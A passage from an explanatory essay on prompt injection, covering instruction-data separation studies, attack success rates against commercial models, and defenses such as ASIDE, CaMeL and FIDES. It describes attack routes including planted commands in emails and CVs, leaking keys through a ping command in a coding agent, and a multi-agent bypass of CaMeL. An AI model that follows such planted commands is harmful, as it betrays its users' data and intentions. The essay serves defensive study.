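> input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ = 1

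The unit now adds any two numbers correctly. Infinitely many pairs add up to 1, and the unit treats them all alike after training on only two. Two correct answers were enough because the form of the function limits what the unit can do everywhere else. A language model has billions of weights and is far more complicated, so no one can work out its behavior on new inputs from its training record in the same way. But the lemma doesn't establish this, which is a fact about large networks and current methods of analysis.

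### Five attacks and two refusals

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* also reports some measurements. To check the assumed overlap, the researchers ran 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the average state of each text at five layers:

| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
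| Distance between the groups | 0.606 | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.755 |

The two kinds of text grew more distinct up to layer 8, then partly converged again. The researchers take this as evidence that the network never fully separates them.

The distance in the table, however, is the maximum mean discrepancy, not total variation. It compares how similar states are within each group and between the groups. Suppose all instructions shared one state and all user texts shared another, with a similarity of 0.8 between the two on a scale where identical states score 1. The discrepancy would be √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even though the groups would not overlap and a guesser would never be wrong. A value below the maximum therefore doesn't show that the groups overlap. The texts also came from different collections, so some of the distance could reflect subject and style rather than provenance.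 Ye and colleagues avoided that problem by using identical text under every tag.

In a behavioral test, the researchers gave Llama and the Mistral model the rules of a financial service and tried five known kinds of attack. Both models refused all five, but the attacks changed the length, tone and framing of their answers. The researchers present this as proof of influence but concede that it doesn't violate semantic-faithful control, since the decision to refuse never changed.

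The refusals aren't much evidence of safety either. Even if the five attacks were a random sample of all attacks, five refusals would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Still, the refusals fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that training only patches over a weakness in the architecture. The paper supports that conclusion by describing the two models' internal geometry as identical, but it reports layer measurements only for Llama, and its figures for shared vocabulary differ, at 65.7% for Llama and 82.3% for Mistral.

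The paper's best evidence comes from earlier work by other researchers, who in 2023 found strings of meaningless text that could make several models comply with harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. One failing input is enough to prove that a particular model violates semantic-faithful control, so the strings prove it for those models only. The paper also cites people who removed a model's refusals by editing its weights, but this has little bearing on prompt injection, since a job applicant can't edit the recruiter's model.

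### Training without a certificate

A few months before the June theorem, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) had come closer to a defensible claim. It accepts that a model may separate commands from data in practice. But its theorem states that for any purely learned separator, some text will make the model treat untrusted words as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". A language model's standard output stage gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle any model that samples from those probabilities might do anything after any text, with or without an attacker. If the theorem means any chance above zero, it is too weak, since a recruiter need not care about a chance of one in a trillion. If it means a substantial chance, it is too strong, because the proof sketch doesn't show that the chance is substantial.

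The paper's gloss on the theorem is better. Training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee against text that an adversary chooses, as long as nothing outside the model records, in a form nobody can forge, where each piece of text came from. With the mistakes above removed, the argument from data and command supports a claim much like this one. *If no mechanism enforces the distinction, training alone does not certify that a model will withstand an adversary who searches for failures.*

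The claim is only that training cannot certify a model as immune to prompt injection. An immune model could already exist, and someone might still certify a finished network by analyzing its weights. The claim also depends on the adversary, because a clean test on randomly chosen CVs doesn't limit how often an applicant who keeps rewording a command could succeed. OpenAI's automated attacker partly addresses this concern because it also searches for commands that work. Each round of search and retraining can remove the failures it finds, but even after a round that finds none, a different attacker might still succeed.

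So far the evidence from trained defenses fits the claim. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review published in September 2026, concludes that studies of training models to rank instructions by source establish "partial risk reduction, not a general solution". The studies used different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

The surviving claim relies less on the missing distinction between data and commands than Willison and Schneier did. A translation model isn't guaranteed to translate perfectly either, but its users mostly manage because few people profit from looking for its mistakes. Prompt injection is worse because people do profit from looking for ways to make it work. Building the distinction into the model would not be enough to prevent it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar exempt ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings, because it supplies the separation their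 theorem requires. But different embeddings only mark the two kinds of text. The trained weights still determine whether the model obeys text marked as data, and the finite-coverage lemma applies to those weights too.

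## Data and command: what trained models distinguish

If planted commands succeed because nothing in the network marks them as data, adding a mark should make them fail. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several language models, using the separate embeddings for instructions and data mentioned earlier.

The testers used a separation score to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. The test uses 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and a text for the model to work on. The testers add an unrelated instruction to each pair and run the model twice, once with the addition among the instructions and once inside the text. For example, the task might be to correct the grammar of a hotel review, and the added instruction might ask for the capital of France. The model should answer "Paris" in the first run, but in the second it should treat the question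 as part of the review and leave it unanswered. A high score requires both, so a model can't earn one by ignoring every added instruction.

In earlier work with this score, Zverev and others found that no model they tested reliably separated instructions from data. Careful prompts and fine-tuning did not solve the problem.

### Rotating the data

ASIDE keeps a word's ordinary embedding for instructions and rotates it for data. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair through 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). With an embedding of only four numbers:

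> "approve" in an instruction: (3, 1, 2, 0)
>
> "approve" in data: (−1, 3, 0, 2)

The rotation is fixed and adds no weights. It also preserves the distances between data words, so the network can reuse much of what it learned about them in pretraining. The program that runs the model decides which text is data, and nothing in the text can change that decision. An email program, for example, can label every incoming message as data.

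Zverev and colleagues modified six models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. They gave unmodified versions the same training. For the unmodified versions, special tokens marked where instructions and data began and ended, and the prompt explained which was which. The experiment therefore compared marking every word of the data with marking only its boundaries.

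The rotation raised the separation score by between 12.3 percentage points, for Llama 2 7B, and 44.1 points, for Mistral 7B, and the models remained about as useful. It also made attacks less successful. The researchers used two standard collections of planted commands, BIPIA and StruQ, each in two parts. The average attack success rates across the six models were:

| Test | Unmodified | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
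| BIPIA-text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | 45% | 36% |

The effect varied widely between models. On StruQ-ID, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. On StruQ-OOD, Llama 2 7B did somewhat worse with the rotation than without it.

A further experiment showed that the mark itself affected whether the model obeyed planted commands. A trained ASIDE model obeyed them almost twice as often when they were given the embeddings of instructions and nothing else was changed.

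A mark added at the input can also fade in later layers. An older design called ISE adds the same learned vector to the embedding of every data word. A probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of an ISE model, but in later layers it did only about as well as on an unmodified model. On average, ISE gave almost no protection against planted commands. The separation lasted better in ASIDE, though not well enough to stop every attack. The internal pattern that represents "this is an instruction" appeared on 39% of the tokens in planted commands in an unmodified model and on 15% in the ASIDE version.

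The missing mark is part of the explanation, but supplying it does not fully solve the problem. The network has to preserve the mark through dozens of layers and then use it, and training only partly achieves this. The models tested were small and had no safety training, so their attack rates are weak evidence about commercial systems. The attacks came from existing collections, and commands designed specifically to defeat the rotation might succeed more often.

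### Tags and style

Commercial chat models rely on role tags, which mark the source of each piece of text, and on training to rank those sources. Wallace and colleagues proposed this training in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". Some of the examples contain conflicts, such as a web page with an order the user never gave, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source.

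Ye and colleagues review later tests of the idea. Moving an instruction from one role to another often left a model's output unchanged. Fine-tuning on the roles could also teach a shortcut. If the trusted instruction is always in the same position in the training examples, the model can learn to recognize it by position instead of role, and it will still pass any test with the same layout.

A model can resist a planted command by recognizing that it came from a web page, in which case the wording doesn't matter. It can also resist by recognizing a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to send a password file to a stranger, but then a new kind of attack may get through. The two look the same from outside the model, which is why Ye and colleagues trained their probes. In the gardening conversation described earlier, the probes' ratings followed the style of a passage and hardly changed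 with its tags.

The researchers then repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four open models. When they moved users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role at most 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes gave the planted command the lowest probability of being a user's, and 70% of the time when they gave it the highest.

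Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist attacks by memorizing them. They point out that a model that has learned to treat all requests to upload files as suspicious will also be less likely to comply when its user makes one.

Their evidence better supports a weaker conclusion. The models they probed had between 20 billion and 120 billion weights, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. Other evidence also suggests that the network retains the true source. Zverev and colleagues trained a probe that could separate instructions from data after several layers of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama model, on prompts designed to rule out clues from individual words. Their probe was trained to use any difference it could find, whereas Ye and colleagues looked for the particular pattern that tags produce in neutral text. Most likely, these models do carry the distinction between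 sources but give it too little weight when the style of a passage points the other way.

The same behavior also causes errors without an attack. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a stray remark on the next line. Every model sometimes put the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One model took a user's remark about having hardly slept and worked a mention of a sleepless night into the middle of a technical question.

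Here the chat software is part of the problem, because it passes the whole message to the model as one block, without marking where the paste ended. The model can only infer the boundary from the layout and wording. As with roles, it tends to classify text by how well it fits. Claude Opus 4.8 treated 19% of casual remarks as part of the paste, but 56% of remarks that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below some code.

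Markers around the pasted text reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models. The error rate fell to 2% for Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Panthi and colleagues also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, neither of these two models made an error in 300 tasks. By the rule of three, that puts their error rates on similar tasks below about 1%. Clear markers and a clear instruction can therefore make a learned distinction very reliable, at least when the pasted text isn't designed to make the model treat it as a command.

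### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

A success rate for attacks on commercial models means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

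If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been higher:

> 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%
>
> 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The attempts were evidently not like that, and the simplest explanation is that some targets were much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The expected success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

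This means that the risk per attempt is lower than average for the hard targets and higher than average for the rest. But it doesn't show that the hard targets are immune. If attacks on them succeeded once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, the expected rate after 100 attempts would be 63.4% instead of 63%, and no test of this size would detect the difference.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. According to figures VentureBeat took from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

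In July 2026 Anthropic reported a large improvement with Claude Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, built with British and American government institutes. The benchmark tests whether planted commands can make an agent do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. On September 1 Anthropic published results from an enlarged version, along with those of Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2.

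| Model | Published | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | – | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The July figures for Opus 5 are for the model without additional safeguards. Other companies' models may have had such safeguards, since Gray Swan tested them as the public receives them. In September the Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection, but general filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests were on. These filters sent some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

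The success rates of planted commands vary far more than the architectures probably do. In September, planted commands succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time against most models from other companies. As far as is known, all of these systems are transformers that receive commands and data in one sequence, so training and safeguards evidently account for much of the difference, although outsiders can't rule out that some companies have added something like ASIDE.

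### What zero out of 129 measured

The July result that attracted the most attention came from Anthropic's test of Opus 5 as a browser agent. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who found the fact that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully" more exciting than any of the model's other scores.

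However, Anthropic measured the zero with auto mode switched on, which adds two filters to the model. One inspects incoming text for planted commands, and the other blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous. Without the filters, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attack worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had failed in 81 of them, so the model itself had also improved a great deal. Safeguards also helped in an earlier browser test, where Anthropic found that an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 8% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% against the same model with improved safeguards.

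Even for the whole product, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of three. This estimate assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try. Schneier, who wrote in 2024 that data and commands could not be separated in current models, described the results only as an improvement in the title of his 2026 post, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

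### A stronger attacker

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies what fails and tries something else. Anthropic warns that static tests can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which human attackers routinely reached success rates of 100% against models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests.

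The Gray Swan benchmark is largely static. Its attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models. Anthropic says that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the resulting attacks, because competitors tailor their attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, and it also means that the 1% for Fable 5.1 measures resistance to attacks that people wrote for other models.

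The rise in Opus 5's rate from 2% to 4.8% shows how much a static score depends on the list of attacks. The benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and from 28 scenarios to 37. The filters that pass requests to Opus 4.8 were also new, but they don't seem to have worsened the results on this benchmark, at least for the two Fable models, so the added attacks and scenarios are the likelier cause.

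Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. It gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 had succeeded. By September, Gray Swan had built a stronger version, with longer training and a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in September, with the models' reasoning switched on. The last column shows the share with Anthropic's filter for incoming text added.

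| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without the filter.

The filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests often sent coding tasks to Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack, and the table includes those answers in Fable 5.1's results. This explains why Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker. Against the stronger attacker, every successful attack in Fable 5.1's test was on an answer from Opus 4.8, whereas some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves.

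Anthropic also argues that the test is harsher than real life. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, and it can try 200 times without consequences. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as the risk to an ordinary user. The objection is weaker for a widely used coding agent, since an attacker can buy a copy, set up a realistic project and practice in private.

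The evidence partly supports both sides of the argument over data and command. Some models refuse more than 99% of planted commands in some tests, so they can tell privileged text from untrusted text most of the time. Willison's claim in June that models can't do this is, taken literally, wrong about them. But his practical advice has always concerned attackers who keep trying, and on that point the record of Opus 5 between July and September supports the pessimists.

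### Thousands of failed attacks

In the July coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Treating those attempts as independent draws from all possible attacks would have put the true success rate below 1%. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published a success rate of 90.93% in the same 40 scenarios. The change in filters can't account for most of the difference, because the older attacker's success rate was only 2.68% with the new filters.

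Counting attempts would have been a mistake, because all 8,000 came from one repertoire, like 300 rewordings of one planted sentence. They therefore show little about what a different attacker can do. Many failures are good evidence that one method doesn't work, but much weaker evidence that no method works.

The same caution applies to the best result so far. In the test with the stronger attacker, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered. The rule of three would give a failure rate below about 0.11%, but the cybersecurity filter had already diverted about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and these may have included the attacks most likely to work. That bound also would not cover an attacker that trained on Fable 5.1's own answers and learned to word its commands to get past the filter.

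Such an attacker might fail too. The results don't rule out that Fable 5.1 would resist every command in these 40 scenarios if it answered everything itself. But a company that wants to rely on this has to do so before it has seen the next attack.

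## Enforcing the separation outside the network

Ordinary computers do not distinguish commands from data either. Most of them keep programs and data in the same memory, as the same kind of numbers. On the x86 processors in many PCs, the byte 80 is the letter P when a program prints it and an instruction to save a value when the processor executes it. Engineers can still block several of the ways a computer could end up running text that a stranger sends, using mechanisms that do not rely on the bytes themselves. So the absence of a distinction from the substrate does not rule out every guarantee that depends on it.

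### Memory, databases and telephone lines

In one common attack, the attacker sends a program more text than it has reserved space for. If the program doesn't check the length, the excess overwrites neighboring memory, including the stored address where the processor will continue after the current routine. The attacker puts instructions in the text and replaces that address with the location of those instructions.

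The no-execute bit, a mark on each block of memory, prevents the last step. If the number leads the processor to a block marked as data, the processor stops the program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, cite this bit as an example of a deterministic protection. It works whatever the attacker writes, but the attacker can still point the number at code already in the program and chain pieces of it together to do harm.

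Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent the overflow itself by confining a program to the space it has reserved. They don't catch mistakes in a program's logic, and a program in either language can still paste a customer's words into a database command. Rust also lets programmers bypass some protections in sections marked "unsafe".

Suppose a shop's program looks up addresses with this command, inserting whatever the customer types between the quotation marks:

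> SELECT address FROM customers WHERE surname = '...'

An attacker types x' OR 'a' = 'a instead of a surname. The database receives:

> SELECT address FROM customers WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'

The quotation mark after x ends the surname, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every customer's address. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the surname separately:

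> Command: SELECT address FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
>
> Value: x' OR 'a' = 'a

The database now looks for a customer whose surname is that whole odd string, and finds nobody. No string can change the command. A customer can still type a neighbor's surname and get the neighbor's address, because the query doesn't check who is asking. The protection also covers only queries where the programmer remembered to use it.

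The old telephone network that Schneier compared with language models had a similar flaw. Exchanges in the United States used a 2,600-hertz tone to signal that a long-distance line was free, and callers who played this tone into the receiver could take control of the line and make free calls. From the 1970s, telephone companies moved the signals to a separate data network that callers could not reach with sound. But the system that became standard, Signalling System No. 7, does little to verify messages from whoever is connected to it. Criminals with access have used it to intercept text messages containing bank codes.

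All these remedies let the content through, and the content can still be false. They only limit what it can cause.

### The confused deputy

A program that acts for other people can also be led to use permissions they don't have. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a protected directory where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", the idea behind David C's phrase about language models.

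The usual remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. If users have to supply a capability instead of a file name, they can't direct the compiler to a file they have no right to change.

An AI agent with access to someone's email acts as that user's deputy while reading text from strangers. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's files.

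### One request through CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison illustrates it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker wrote that email and included a false address for Bob and a command to forward the whole inbox.

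1. *The plan.* The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.
2. *The labels.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the email, it attaches a label recording that the text came from an untrusted source.
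3. *The untrusted text.* The quarantined model reads the email and may fall for everything in it. But it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program accepts only an email address from it. It returns the attacker's address, which the interpreter also labels as untrusted because it came from the email.
4. *The policy check.* Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that recipients must be trusted. The attacker's address isn't, so the system can stop and ask the user.

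Willison's original design had no equivalent of the labels and the final check, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker.

The command to forward the inbox fails for a different reason. The plan depends on the user's request r and the tool descriptions t, but not on the email. For any two emails e and e′:

> plan(r, t, e) = plan(r, t, e′)

The email never reaches the privileged model, so it can't change the plan, even if that model would follow every planted command it received. If the software picks tokens partly by chance, the probability of each plan is the same whatever the email says. This protection is an application of the erasure theorem.

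This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines it as confining an agent to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A plan may contain branches, such as "if the meeting is on Friday, book a room". Untrusted text can affect which branch the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions contain no planted commands, so it no longer holds if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request. It also assumes that every action goes through the interpreter and that the interpreter works correctly.

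That last assumption is not entirely safe. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its labels catch every flow of information, and they found one that the labels miss. Suppose a program sets two variables, A and B, to "yes". If the user's bank balance is high, it changes A to "no". If A is still "yes", it changes B to "no". At the end, B is "yes" only if the balance is high. When the balance is high, the program never runs the line that changes B, so CaMeL doesn't label B as secret, and the program can reveal it in an email. The labels can therefore fail to protect a secret, though this doesn't let a planted command into the plan, since the privileged model would have to write such a program itself.

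### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies similar labels to an agent that plans one step at a time. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Ann, Bill and Claire may read one document, and Bill, Claire and Dan may read another, only Bill and Claire may read a summary of both.

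FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model, which refers to them by names such as "email 1". The model can open a hidden result, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy may block it from using important tools. It can also query a quarantined model and restrict its answer, for example to "yes" or "no" when checking whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but cannot use that answer to pass the planning model a new instruction.

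Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of the particular steps an agent took, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets. Then:

> g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public part

Once the agent's steps are fixed, secrets can't change what an outsider sees, but they can still affect which steps the agent takes. If an agent emails a client only when a balance exceeds $1 million, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because they thought blocking such leaks would rule out too many useful actions. Their proof also assumes a deterministic model. Garby and colleagues later proved a stronger property for programs in a small language of their own and checked the proof in Lean. Their result covers models whose answers are partly random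 and agents that write and run code, and it allows leaks only through whether a program finishes.

### What the guarantee costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when they were not under attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
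| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The average share across the four settings falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. The researchers counted 152 planted commands that succeeded against the unprotected agent and none that succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. The benchmark's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after inspecting them. They explained that the policy had permitted the action in some cases of this kind, so whether an attack succeeded depended partly on the policy.

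Later tests also found that such defenses left many ordinary tasks unfinished. In an adapted rerun of CaMeL for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans first. Its controls on the flow of information stopped the last four successful attacks out of 949, but cut task completion from 53% to 29%. Most of the rejected plans would have fed untrusted results into a tool that required trusted input.

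Using a fixed plan lowers task completion less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. It lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures reflect the effect of the fixed plan, not of checking what goes into each action. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

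Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is in practice, because products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions. In their AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for all such actions completed only 24.3% of tasks when nobody was available to approve them. A version of FIDES that took the policy into account when planning completed 59.1%, because it needed approval only for actions that failed a check. Fewer requests should also make users less likely to approve one without reading it.

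Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's developer toolkit, Agent Framework. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. In one of the attacks these prototypes address, a stranger posts in a public code repository, asking the agent to reveal information from a private one.

The case for these systems depends less on attack tests than the case for a trained model does. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on a group of cooperating agents based on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded, with or without CaMeL. The researchers warn that the result without CaMeL may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The result with CaMeL is also supported by an argument that covers commands nobody has tried yet, as long as its assumptions hold for the whole group.

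### When secure agents work together

Those assumptions can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database that contained a planted command. The coordinating agent had the details summarized without showing them to its privileged model. It then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send that summary to Julie.

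That sentence was the third agent's instruction, so its privileged model treated the planted command as part of a trusted request. It wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. The group failed to follow the user's plan even though each agent had followed its own. Inferring that the group was secure because each member was secure would be the fallacy of composition described earlier.

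The researchers' remedy is a new version that resembles a parameterised query. The coordinator sends a fixed instruction and passes the summary separately, as a value that the next privileged model never reads. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection and zero with the new version. The new version still has the labeling gap that Garby and colleagues found, so its software may not enforce the rule in every case.

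### False content and missing plans

Even a perfectly enforced plan can carry false content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. A command planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives.

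Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They offer six designs, which leave an attacker different amounts of room:

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
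| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans while another reads | Change the values the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
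| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model replies | Affect the steps before its removal |

They suggest the map-reduce and dual LLM designs for screening CVs. With map-reduce, a separate model could read each CV and return only a score, and ordinary software would then rank the scores. A command planted in one CV therefore couldn't affect anyone else's score. It could still raise that candidate's own score, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that this kind of influence doesn't require a model to mistake data for a command.

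An attacker can also exploit the branches of a legitimate plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Such an agent might plan in advance to close any cookie notice it meets. If an attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent follows its plan and clicks through to the attacker's website. A policy can't easily prevent this because the action is only a click at some position on the screen. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but these defenses are probabilistic.

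The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Planning ahead is harder on a screen. An average plan there needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

Some tasks can't be fully planned until the agent reads the untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarize a report about a software problem, which finds that the problem depends on another one and decides to summarize both. This is useful, but the agent has changed its task because of something it read, which is also how prompt injection works. In AgentDojo, the actions depend on untrusted text in 5% of the office tasks and about 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of these, as intended.

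### Someone has to write the policy

A developer can list the permissions an ordinary phone app needs before anyone installs it, but the permissions an agent needs change with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to add a comment to a report, saying that the work is finished, and then asks for a summary of the report. The agent needs permission to write in one comment box for the first request and no write permission for the second. Software would have to determine these permissions from a sentence or two, possibly with untrusted text already in the conversation.

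*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a small mistake could let an attacker steal secret keys. The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. A command hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address would then send the keys to the attacker.

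The same paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy is right. Some rules are also hard to express. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks its policy at each tool call, which doesn't suit requirements about a whole run, such as a rule that the agent must eventually return any money it holds for a customer. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about asking users to think about security policies at all, after two decades of struggling with them himself.

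For these reasons, the systems-security researchers treat separation as one layer among several. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends giving an agent only the access its current task requires, and tracking where information goes after the agent reads it. It also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such a separation to a no-execute bit that works only some of the time.

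### From the network to the system

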